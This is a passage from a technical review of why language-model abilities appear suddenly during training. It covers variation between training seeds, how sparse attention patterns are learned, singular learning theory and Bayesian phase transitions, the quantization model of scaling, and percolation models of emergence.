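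The Qwen experiment is less a test of knowledge than its use of MMLU suggests. It mainly separates models that can answer in the required format from models that can't, whereas the jump that Du and colleagues studied starts from 25%. Format does seem to matter for that jump too. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The models averaged 26% on MMLU when they had to pick a letter, and 37% when the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the answers' own words. The models evidently knew some answers before they could match them to letters. In a single training run of a model with 13 billion parameters, the score on the lettered version jumped at about 800 billion tokens, under both accuracy and a continuous metric. Schaeffer and Koyejo, who had argued that many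 jumps come from the metric, co-wrote the paper.

Chance had a different effect in a test of English grammar. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained models with 80 random seeds per setting to turn a statement such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, "does", to the front. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fit both rules. Models with three layers scored around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models had settled on a rule, but which one depended on the seed.

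A run that scores 0% here has learned something other than the correct rule and isn't just slow to learn it. The mean score across runs also jumped when the researchers varied the share of training sentences that favoured the correct rule, rising from near 0% to about 80% as that share reached 10%.

### The moment an ability appears

Chance also affects when a model learns something. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most of the runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which released 154 checkpoints per run.

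Each test used a single prompt. In the copying test, the model read a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and had to supply the missing one. The ability counted as present if the model gave the correct token the highest probability. To find when the ability appeared, Baherwani and colleagues tested a checkpoint halfway through the run, then one halfway through the half that contained the change, and so on. This took about 8 tests instead of 154. The method works only if models keep the ability once they have it, and the researchers report that these models did.

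All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned to copy, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The timing varied widely between runs of the same size, though larger models learned earlier on average. In one run with 410 million parameters, the probability of the correct number rose from near zero to about 0.6 between two neighbouring checkpoints.

The researchers then compared the checkpoint just after each jump with the one just before it. For one attention head at a time, they forced the earlier model to attend to the same places in the prompt as the later model, without changing the earlier model's parameters. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. Copying the attention patterns of the top 16 heads at once recovered most of the improvement. Two of these heads showed the patterns of an induction head and a previous-token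 head. The results were similar on three other tasks, such as continuing a numbered list.

The earlier model could therefore already use the information once it attended to the right places. This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, but the heads were chosen by their effect on the same prompt, so the recovery looks somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

Testing an ability with a single prompt also makes it look more unified than it is. Within one run, performance on different prompts for the copying test jumped at different times. The 16 most important attention heads for two of these prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads.

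### Why some attention patterns take longer to learn

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built two artificial tasks in which they did know it. In the first, the model reads 16 random bits and produces 16 more, each of which depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. A one-layer transformer learned the output bits one at a time, each with a sudden drop in loss, in an order that varied with the seed. At one drop the researchers examined closely, two heads abruptly narrowed their attention to the relevant bits. When the researchers biased attention towards the right bits from the start, the plateaus in the loss disappeared. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) had reported a similar result in other small transformers.

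The task was easiest when very few or nearly all of the input bits mattered, and hardest when about half did. With 32 input bits, models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, suggests that the model is in effect searching through possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16 but 12,870 ways to choose eight. On this view, each attention head is like a lottery ticket, and larger models learn sooner because they have more heads. Adding heads lowered the final loss on this task, even when the researchers kept the total width fixed by making each head smaller.

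But these results don't show that the model learns by random search. Barak and colleagues found evidence against random search on a very similar puzzle, where the gradient contained a faint signal from the start. In their formula for a single neuron, that signal is weakest when about half the bits matter, so a slow build-up of the signal would make the same patterns hardest.

The second task tests the effect of context length. The model reads successive rows of coloured cells, in which each cell's colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. It must infer from the earlier rows which of 256 rule sets applies. The useful attention pattern is the same small window at every row length, yet longer rows produced longer plateaus. At 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When attention was biased towards that window, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every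 length.

The researchers kept the number of tokens per batch constant, so longer rows also meant fewer examples per step, which may explain part of the delay. Still, the later jump with longer rows agrees in direction with the calculation by Muşat and colleagues, in which the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the number of items. It also agrees with *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen, 2025), which works out for a toy model how shorter sequences and repeated material make the jump happen earlier.

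### Replies from the phase-transition and measurement views

The variation between seeds counts against the simplest phase-transition account, in which an ability switches on at a critical model size. Defenders of that account can reasonably reply that two states can coexist at a first-order transition. *Exploring first-order phase transitions with population annealing* (2017) describes how measurements of a finite system then show two peaks. In the toy model of boiling, every sample is all liquid or all gas, while the share that is gas rises smoothly with temperature. Training runs that fall into two clusters, with a success rate that rises gradually with model size, look much the same.

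Random timing fits this picture as well. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the delay in grokking to networks getting stuck in a poor state until the randomness of training carries them out. Water below its freezing point can likewise stay liquid for an unpredictable time before it freezes.

The reply remains an analogy unless there is evidence that the range in which both clusters appear narrows as the system grows. In physics it narrows rapidly, according to *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011). The addition experiment can't test this, because model size was the control variable. The Qwen experiment comes closer, since it varied the share of MMLU questions at two model sizes. The larger model needed a smaller share, but the researchers did not measure whether its runs were split over a narrower range.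 Kendiukhov's version of the view depends less on this evidence, because it concerns transitions during training.

The main difficulty for the measurement view is that the clusters still appear in the loss, which has no threshold that could split one group of runs into two. Defenders can answer that the average over many runs often changes smoothly with size, and that Schaeffer and colleagues were writing about how whole model families change. But the average doesn't describe any particular model. In the worked example, no model scores 54, which is the mean at the third size.

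They have a better case for doubting that the jumps in Baherwani's curves are abrupt. Probability is continuous, but progress near zero is hard to see on a graph of it. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is almost invisible, although it cuts the loss from 9.2 to 4.6. The visible rise from 1% to 60% cuts the loss by a further 4.1. A graph of the loss might therefore show earlier progress. Most neighbouring checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the jump could have happened gradually between them.

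### Repeated runs in larger models

It is unclear how much chance matters in the models people use. The same Pythia runs have quite similar benchmark averages. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters and sudden spikes in training loss. But the averages hide some differences. After correcting for chance agreement, two runs of the same size agreed on individual answers only about half as much as they could have.

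Some evidence suggests that these differences shrink as models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models trained with different seeds. The models became less alike between steps 256 and 2,000, as they began to use context. Afterwards the larger ones slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are more sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings they tried came close to the best loss, and at 134 million, 28.1% did. They varied settings and not just seeds, but their result is a reason to be careful about applying odds measured in tiny networks to large ones.

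Some features of training vary little even in small models. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tested six model sizes with three seeds each. The times at which the models learned hard tasks typically differed by 300 to 3,600 steps, but the models always learned easy tasks before hard ones. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that performance on one task temporarily fell below chance in all nine of the Pythia runs it tested.

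Repeated runs of larger models don't settle the matter. The ten 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues differed by less than one percentage point on most benchmarks, but their training stopped at 210 billion tokens, long before the 13-billion-parameter model jumped on MMLU, so they can't show whether the timing of that jump varies. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that random variation between runs can change accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters, and that all the models tested failed at simple two-step reasoning. Such small differences are ordinary noise and don't show that some runs succeed while others fail. The models may have been too small, or too little trained, for any run to succeed.

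No one has published repeated runs of the largest models across a jump. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that varying the seed takes too much compute at large scales and proposes measuring the variation among the last few checkpoints of one run instead. This is useful for estimating ordinary noise, but it would probably miss the clusters, since a run that has failed to learn a skill is likely to fail at all of those checkpoints. Even ten runs may be too few. If each run has a 10% chance of learning a skill, all ten will fail about 35% of the time, which would make a rare ability look impossible.

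An experiment that needs less compute could at least identify the source of the chance variation. Most of the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues used changed the starting parameters and the data together, but at 160 million parameters the collection also includes runs that change only one of the two. Checking when skills emerge in those runs would show whether a model's starting parameters largely determine when it learns a skill, or whether the order of the training text matters as much.

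## Whether sudden learning comes from the training path or from a change in the best solution

By the time a Pythia model suddenly learns to copy a number, it has trained for longer and seen more text, and either could be the cause. A better solution may have been available all along, but gradient descent was stuck on a plateau and took time to reach it. Or the earlier text may have favoured a simpler solution, and the additional text made a more complex one better.

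A change in the best solution can produce sudden learning without a plateau. Suppose a statistician has ten noisy measurements of a very slightly curved relationship. A straight line is the sensible fit, because any bend could be noise. With ten thousand measurements the bend is clear, and a curve fits better. The statistician was never stuck on the straight line, and the point at which to switch could be estimated without knowing how the fitting software works.

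*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of transition. In a dynamical transition, a training run leaves one plateau and reaches another. In a Bayesian transition, the best solution given the data changes as the number of examples grows. Either can happen without the other. Explaining how a stuck run leaves its plateau requires analysing the gradient, but a change in the best solution can be derived without that analysis.

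Grokking can involve both the training path and a change in the best solution. The training examples are fixed, so the best solution cannot change during the run, and the long delay before the network generalises must come from the path. But in the account by Huang and colleagues, the network learns the rule only if it has more than a critical amount of data, and that threshold is determined by which solution is best.

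### The cost of a solution

Bayesian analysis gives every possible setting of a network's parameters a weight, called its posterior probability, which depends on how well the setting fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. A solution here means a region of similar settings around a point of low loss. Its total weight depends on how low the loss is at its best point and on how much of the region has nearly as low a loss.

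Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, turns this into a formula. For n training examples, the cost of a solution is approximately

cost = nL + λ log n

where L is its loss per example and λ is its effective complexity, which the literature calls the local learning coefficient. The posterior weight is proportional to e^(−cost), so the solution with the lowest cost has the most weight.

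The λ term comes from the share of parameter settings in the region that fit the data almost as well as the best one. The share with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With n examples, differences in loss below about 1/n are too small to detect, so the share that fits about as well as the minimum is roughly n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of that share is λ log n. In simple cases, λ is half the number of independent directions that raise the loss. Neural networks have many directions that leave the loss unchanged, so their λ can be far below half the number of parameters.

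Now take two solutions. The complex one has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 5, so in the simple case it pins down ten more parameters. It has the lower cost once 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, or

n / log n > 5 / 0.01 = 500

which happens at about 4,200 examples. The table shows the posterior share of the complex solution if these are the only two candidates.

| Examples (n) | Extra cost of the simple solution, 0.01n | Extra cost of the complex solution, 5 log n | Share of the complex solution |
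|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 | 40.0 | 0.004% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 41.5 | 19% |
| 4,200 | 42 | 41.7 | 57% |
| 4,500 | 45 | 42.1 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 42.6 | 99.9% |

The share climbs from 10% to 90% over about 500 examples, or 12% of the wait. If the gap in λ were 50 instead of 5, the crossing would come at about 54,500 examples, but the climb would still take only about 500, or 1% of the wait. Relative to the wait, the change therefore approaches a true jump as the difference in complexity grows.

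The formula holds for large n and leaves out constants that can matter when n is small. It also describes an ideal learner that can weigh every parameter setting at once, whereas gradient training moves from one setting to the next and may never come near the best one.

### A network that draws polygons

Chen and colleagues compared the ideal learner with gradient training in a network small enough to analyse. The network's task is to compress six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then reconstruct all six. Each input the network keeps corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and any others are lost. In the solutions that matter, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon.

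| Solution | Effective complexity λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth input ignored | 7 | 0.069 |
| Pentagon, with a constant guess for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.062 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.048 |

The hexagon fixes three more numbers than the plain pentagon (the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one offset), so its λ is higher by 1.5. The theory predicted that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When the researchers sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets at each size, the switch came between 600 and 700.

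They then trained the network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting many of the runs near a square so that they would pass through several solutions. The loss paused at the values belonging to the polygons, as the theory had predicted. Each drop in loss generally came with a rise in the estimated λ, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

It was less successful with the moves between pauses. The researchers saw runs go from a square to a pentagon, and from there to a pentagon with a constant guess, but they never saw one go from a pentagon to a hexagon, although 1,000 examples are enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. They suggest that this move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. Training also reached the pentagon with a guess even though, by the formula's two main terms, it is not the best solution at any amount of data, because the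 hexagon has a lower loss and is no more complex.

Chen and colleagues state that there is "no *necessary* relation" between the two kinds of transition. They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever training moves from one solution to another, which of the two has the higher posterior probability also switches at some amount of data. Their analysis supports this for all the moves they saw except two, where it was inconclusive. But the hypothesis compares only the two solutions involved, and a third may be better than both. The hypothesis could therefore be true of every move in a training run without explaining when the move happened or why the run missed the best solution.

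### Learning to copy the previous token

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, made a similar calculation for a mechanism found in real language models, the previous-token head on which an induction head depends. Their network has one attention layer with one head. It reads sequences of 25 random tokens from a vocabulary of five and must output, at every position, the token just before it. (The first position takes the last token of the sequence.)

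The calculation averages over all the network's weights, which leaves a penalty for each possible attention pattern. Part of the penalty comes from the weights' starting distribution and is smaller for patterns that small weights can produce. The other part measures how badly the pattern fits the training data, and it matters more as examples are added. Because the task treats all positions alike, the researchers could describe the relevant patterns with just two order parameters. One is the strength of even attention to the whole sequence, and the other is the strength of attention to the previous token.

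The outcome depends on the type of attention. In softmax attention, which standard transformers use, the weights that a head gives to the tokens must add up to one, so by default the head spreads its attention evenly. Linear attention, a simpler version common in theoretical work, doesn't have this constraint, so a head can give every token a weight of zero.

| | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
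|---|---|---|
| Very few examples | Even attention | Almost no attention |
| First change | Jump to copying at about 300 examples: first-order transition | Even attention grows continuously from zero: second-order transition |
| Later change | None | Copying gradually replaces even attention from about 320 examples: crossover |

With softmax attention, the loss has two minima, one with very weak copying and one with strong copying, and is higher between them. More data lowers the strong-copying minimum relative to the other. At about 300 examples it becomes the lower of the two, and the best solution jumps to it without passing through the patterns in between. The number of examples needed for this jump grows roughly as L log² L, where L is the sequence length, so going from 25 tokens to 50 about triples it.

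With linear attention, the theory predicts the first transition at about 23 examples, but the paper reports it at about 100 in the experiments. The later shift to copying looks like a second transition but has no critical point. Reversing the signs of both order parameters leaves the loss unchanged. The first transition breaks this symmetry, and there is no further symmetry to break afterwards.

This is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, with a control variable (the number of examples), an order parameter and a limit in which the change becomes exactly sharp. The whole objective function is multiplied by a factor that grows with the sequence length and with how far the researchers scale down the noise. In the experiments the factor was 750, so a difference of 0.01 before multiplication gives odds of about 1,800 to 1.

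To check the theory, Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 dataset sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences. They used Adam, then a noisy form of gradient descent that samples from the posterior if run long enough. The order parameters followed the predictions closely under both methods, and the softmax networks jumped where the theory predicted.

These checks are stronger for softmax attention than for linear attention. All the softmax runs reached the best solution, but some of the linear runs got stuck at a higher loss, and the researchers left those out of the Adam results. They acknowledge that the theory and noiseless training can disagree when training gets stuck, so the agreement for linear attention comes partly from excluding those runs. The noisy sampling started from the solutions that Adam had found, which makes it a less independent test than it appears. The task is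 also far from language modelling, since the tokens are random and the network is given the right answer at every position.

### What timing and training paths leave open

Muşat and colleagues calculated from the gradient how long an induction head takes to form, in stages whose durations are proportional to the context length L and to L². Lavie and colleagues identify these with the stages in their own theory, but point out that such results cannot distinguish a phase transition from a crossover. Suppose a change is centred on step L². If its width is always a tenth of L², the curve keeps the same smooth shape at every context length, as in a crossover. If its width is proportional to L, the change looks more and more like a jump as L grows, as in a phase transition. The delay is proportional to L² in both cases, so telling them apart requires calculating the width as well.

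The Bayesian theory has the opposite gap, because it can predict where training should end but not the route or how long it takes. The theory's objective function defines a landscape over attention patterns. When the researchers plotted training runs of the linear network on this landscape, the runs did not follow the direction of steepest descent. Gradient descent changes the individual weights, and a small step in the weights need not be downhill on the landscape. The objective also depends on how many settings of the weights produce each pattern, which can't be determined from the gradient at a single setting.

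### Stages in the training of transformers

Researchers can't calculate λ exactly for a language model, but they can estimate it. They start from a checkpoint, move the parameters around nearby with some added noise, and measure how much the loss rises. A small rise means that many parameter changes are harmless, so λ is low.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for matching changes in the model.

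| Training steps | Main change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and begins to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model makes better use of context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The method located these boundaries without using prior knowledge of induction heads, and other training runs gave similar ones. In the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction mechanism were starting to connect before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's output.

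Hoogland and colleagues use the Bayesian theory as an analogy and leave open whether changes in λ cause the changes in the model. One of their findings is hard to reconcile with the usual Bayesian transition, in which loss falls and complexity rises. λ fell while the previous-token heads formed. It also fell for long periods in a second transformer, which learned to fit linear relationships from examples in its prompt, even as that model kept improving on typical prompts. If a later solution has both a lower loss and a lower λ, it is the better solution under the formula at every amount of data, so extra data cannot explain the change. Training must have been slow to find it. This inference is tentative, because λ is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss and a model in mid-training isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues say that no current theory fully accounts for these stages.

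Later work extends the idea to other kinds of training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses the same trade-off to explain why a transformer learns one solution to a task and later replaces it with another. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the cost formula for reinforcement learning, with the shortfall in reward replacing the loss. They tested it on a simulated mouse searching for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in many episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

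The mouse first learned to move up or left at random. Then it learned to head for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. In 25 runs with the same settings, the average estimate of λ rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third, and reward improved sharply at each change of stage. With some other settings, every run skipped the middle stage, and with one, only some did. The theory can explain why a change of settings removes a stage, because the middle solution may never be the best by the theory's measure. It less easily explains why runs that differ only in their seed go through different stages.

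Elliott and colleagues tested whether reward and complexity would rise together in steps, but did not derive the formula's critical amounts of data for their network. Theories of the training path predict similar steps. For example, a linear network learns its strongest relationship first and adds the others one at a time, becoming more complex with each drop in loss. Steps in which performance improves as complexity rises therefore fit both explanations. Neither explanation has been fully connected to real training. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that it is unclear how gradient training relates to the Bayesian description, and proposes a mathematical link for the late part of training. Barez and colleagues say that the link between plateau theories and the specialisation of attention heads is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

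### Consequences for the two disputes

The copying result is an exact but narrow example of emergence as a phase transition. The same task produces a jump with one type of attention and a gradual shift with another, so learning to copy is not inherently sudden. Hoogland and colleagues also expect qualitative changes to be more gradual in larger models, whereas a single transition that sharpened with model size would make them more abrupt. One possible reason is that a large model goes through many small transitions at different times.

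Phase transitions can also come from the training process, not only from changes in the best solution. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) derives one in a solvable linear network, where a direction that carries information about the task separates from the random background of the weights at a critical training time. Depending on the settings, this happens after a single update or much later. Whether a change is a true phase transition is therefore a separate question from whether it comes from the training path.

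Lavie and colleagues have shown that a sudden change can be derived without following the gradient, which gives some support to Arora and Goyal's decision not to base their theory on an analysis of gradient training. But Lavie and colleagues' calculation still starts from the network's equations and the distribution of its weights, as that analysis does, and leaves out only the path the weights take during training. This makes it very different from a theory based on scaling laws.

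The training path still matters. With the missing hexagon and the stuck linear-attention runs, the best solution was available but training did not reach it. The wide variation in timing between seeds in the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied also suggests that the path matters. The amount of data at which the best solution changes depends on the data and the network, not on the seed, so if that change alone set the timing, runs of the same design should jump at about the same point.

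The Bayesian calculation can reasonably be used to find how much data is needed before a solution becomes the best one, and the analysis of the gradient to find how long training takes to reach it. The jump should then come once there has been enough of both data and time, though in the polygon network training can also settle on a solution that is never the best. Neither calculation is available for GPT-3's addition. A Bayesian explanation would have to show that addition has a lower loss or a lower λ in a larger network, and nobody knows how to calculate either.

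### Separating the two causes in a language model

An experiment could separate the two causes by fixing the amount of text. Hoogland's small model would suit this because its induction heads form within 17,000 steps and training it many times would be practical. Researchers could take the text it had read by step 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 and so on, train a new copy from scratch on each set for far longer than the original run, and see which copies form induction heads.

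| Test | If the original run was stuck | If the best solution changed |
|---|---|---|
| Train for much longer on the text read before the jump | The heads form anyway | The heads do not form, however long training lasts |
| Start with the heads in place and train on that same text | The heads remain | The heads disappear, if training can escape from them |
| Repeat with many seeds | The timing varies widely | The necessary amount of text is about the same each time |

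The second test is needed because failure in the first could mean either that the heads are not part of the best solution for the text or that the copy is still stuck. If heads already in place disappear during further training, a different solution is better for the text. If they survive, the result is less clear, because in a first-order transition either solution can stay stable for a while after the other becomes better. Adding noise to the training steps would help, since it gives a run more chances to leave a solution that is only locally good.

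The main difficulty is repetition, because a model may memorise text that it reads hundreds of times. Memorising could use the capacity that the heads need or remove the reason to form them. The researchers would therefore need a control, such as a larger set of text repeated the same number of times.

The masking experiment in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* is some evidence that sudden learning comes from the training path. If induction heads emerged only once there was enough data to make them useful, hiding 95% of the training samples while the heads were emerging should have delayed them, and it did not. But the remaining 5% was still new text, and the model had already trained on all the data that came before the masking.

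## Whether the structure of the data is enough to explain the jumps

The Bayesian calculation for copying needs the network's equations as well as the data. Some theories of emergence instead start from what the data contain, such as how often each skill is useful or which facts are connected. They assume little about the network and almost nothing about the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. If these theories are right, a skill should appear at about the same amount of data in any model that can learn it.

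### Many small jumps and one smooth loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed the best-known theory of this kind. It has three hypotheses:

- Predicting text requires a very large number of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained models learn the most useful ones first. Scale lets a model get further down the list.
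- The frequencies with which the quanta are useful follow a power law.

Suppose the kth quantum on the list helps with a share p_k of all tokens, where

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

and α is a positive constant. Suppose also that each token depends on one quantum, and that its loss is b before the model learns that quantum and a afterwards. Once the model has learned the first n quanta, the average loss is

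loss = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + c × n^(−α)

where c is a constant. The last step replaces the sum by the area under the curve k^(−(α+1)) beyond n, which is proportional to n^(−α).

If α is 0.5, the frequencies are proportional to k^(−1.5) and the remaining loss, the part above a, is proportional to 1/√n:

| Quanta learned | Tokens that need an unlearned quantum | Fall in the remaining loss from the next quantum |
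|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 3.8% | 0.12% |
| 1,600 | 1.9% | 0.03% |

Learning four times as many quanta halves the remaining loss. When the model learns the 101st quantum, the loss on the tokens that need it drops from b to a at once, but the total loss hardly changes. Abilities can therefore appear abruptly even when the scaling law is smooth.

To relate quanta to model size and the amount of text, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters and needs the same number of examples. If α is 0.5, halving the remaining loss then takes either a model four times larger or eight times as much text. The text has to grow more because rarer quanta appear in it less often. Nam and colleagues later obtained the same exponents from equations of training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the idea to models that read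 the same text repeatedly. Repetition adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model should depend on how much unique text there is.

### Evidence from puzzles and from language models

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on 500 odd-or-even bit puzzles, each depending on three particular bits out of 100. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Small networks learned individual puzzles suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell approximately as a power law. The results were noisier when they varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, possibly because the starting parameters influenced which puzzles a network learned.

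*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured the smoothing on 64 similar puzzles. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as that for a typical puzzle. Both experiments show that the mechanism works when the data consist of separate skills, but the researchers had built the data that way.

The evidence from language models fits the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single quantum, though they note that these sharp drops could be noise because they had only one run per size. For most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on many quanta, but concede that it might be simpler to treat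 learning as gradual. Their suggestion also makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve.

The researchers also tried to find the quanta. If two tokens produce similar gradients, the model probably uses the same parameters to predict both, so they grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients, using only tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted confidently and correctly. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continue a numbered sequence.

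The theory predicts that group size falls with rank as a power law with exponent −(α+1). Michaud and colleagues measured α as 0.083 from the models' scaling law, which gives −1.08. The groups gave −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agreement is weak evidence for the theory. The value of 0.083 describes how the whole loss falls, but the theory concerns only the part above a constant. DeepMind's Chinchilla formula subtracts a constant, and its exponent for model size is 0.34, which would predict −1.34. The measurement fits both values of α, although halving the remaining loss would take about 4,000 times as many skills if α is 0.083 and about 8 times as many if it is 0.34.

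The theory also predicts how two measurable exponents are related. If the exponent for model size is 0.34, the exponent for data should be 0.34/1.34, or 0.25. The published Chinchilla value was 0.28, which is close, but *Physics of Skill Learning* cites a later analysis of the same experiments that found 0.37.

### What a power law can show

Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequencies follow a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) tries to derive it. Brill represents possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid and randomly joins neighbouring points that a model can handle in the same way. With few joins, the points form separate clusters, each acting as a quantum. Near a critical density of joins, the cluster sizes follow a power law with α equal to 1. Above that density, one huge cluster dominates, and a model improves by approximating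 a single function ever more finely.

The value of 1 is well above the 0.34 for Chinchilla, though Brill leaves open how to convert his measure of model size into parameters. His ideal learner also fits each cluster gradually, starting with the largest, so the quanta don't have to be learned in jumps.

Scaling laws may not require a power law in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that transformers trained to predict random walks on graphs followed scaling laws even when the data had no power-law structure.

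There is a more general reason why a scaling law can't show that abilities arrive suddenly. Suppose a model's remaining loss on a quantum is some function f of the number of times it has met that quantum. After T tokens, it has met the kth quantum about p_k × T times, so the total remaining loss is

Σ p_k × f(p_k × T) ∝ T^(−α/(α+1))

The exponent is the same whether f drops in one step or declines gradually, provided that f eventually falls fast enough. Only the constant in front changes. The smooth loss is therefore compatible with hidden jumps but is not evidence for them, so that evidence has to come from measuring individual skills.

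### How separate facts join into a cluster

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, study how facts are connected. They call an ability emergent only if several tasks improve abruptly at about the same time and the model learns, at that point, a structure in the data that explains the improvement.

The model was a small transformer trained on an artificial language. The language's grammar fixes how parts of speech combine, and its type constraints fix which words can go together, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. The main version of the language had 900 entities, such as "man", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall", divided evenly among ten classes. The model read new sentences at every training step. It learned to write sentences, unscramble them and build them from given words.

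The order parameters were the share of the model's sentences that were grammatical and the shares that obeyed different type constraints. They changed at different times:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| About 100 | Grammar |
| About 1,000 | Which subjects, verbs and objects go together, with a jump from almost 0% to almost 100% |
| About 10,000 | Which descriptions suit which entities, with slower growth from a little above 10% to 30–35% |

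The model got better at unscrambling and building sentences shortly after the second and third changes. On descriptions, a model that knows only the grammar would score about 10%, because there are ten classes. Lubana and colleagues calculate that remembering the pairs it had read would raise its score to 20% at most. The trained model scored higher than that, so it must have inferred some pairs it had never read.

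They explain this inference with percolation, the mathematics of how randomly placed links join into large clusters. Suppose the training text includes the statements that a man walks, that a man is stoic and that a lawyer walks. A chain of links connects the lawyer to being stoic, so the model can infer that a lawyer may be stoic. No chain connects the lawyer to ringing, which appears in the text only with telephones.

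Let there be E entities and K properties, and let p be the chance that the model has met any particular pair. An entity has links to about pK properties, and each of those has links to about pE entities. Two steps along the links therefore lead to about p²EK entities. If this number is below 1, chains soon die out. If it is above 1, they spread through much of the graph. The threshold is

p = 1/√(EK), or √(EK) links in total

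With 1,000 entities and 4,000 properties, a large cluster starts to form at about 2,000 links, out of 4 million possible pairs. Its share of the graph grows from zero with a kink, which makes this a second-order transition. The kink sharpens as the numbers of entities and properties increase. These numbers give percolation a clear definition of the system's size, which studies of language models lack.

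If the network generalises when the links join up, four times as many descriptive properties should double the wait. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, K, and found that the third change moved as predicted and the first two stayed put. But the delay in learning to unscramble descriptive sentences grew faster than predicted, as K^1.5, so four times as many properties made it eight times as long. With 1,800 entities instead of 900, the exponent rose to nearly 2. The researchers can't explain this, but suspect an interaction with other things the model was learning.

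The theory predicts how the change shifts better than it predicts where the change occurs. The formula predicts that the links in the main experiment will join up at about 4,000 distinct pairs, but 10,000 batches of sentences probably contain far more than that. Presumably the network has to be trained on a pair several times, or needs more than a chain of links, before it makes the inference. A stricter test would track individual pairs and check whether the network accepts a new pair only after a chain connects its two members.

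### Whether skills built from concepts have a transition

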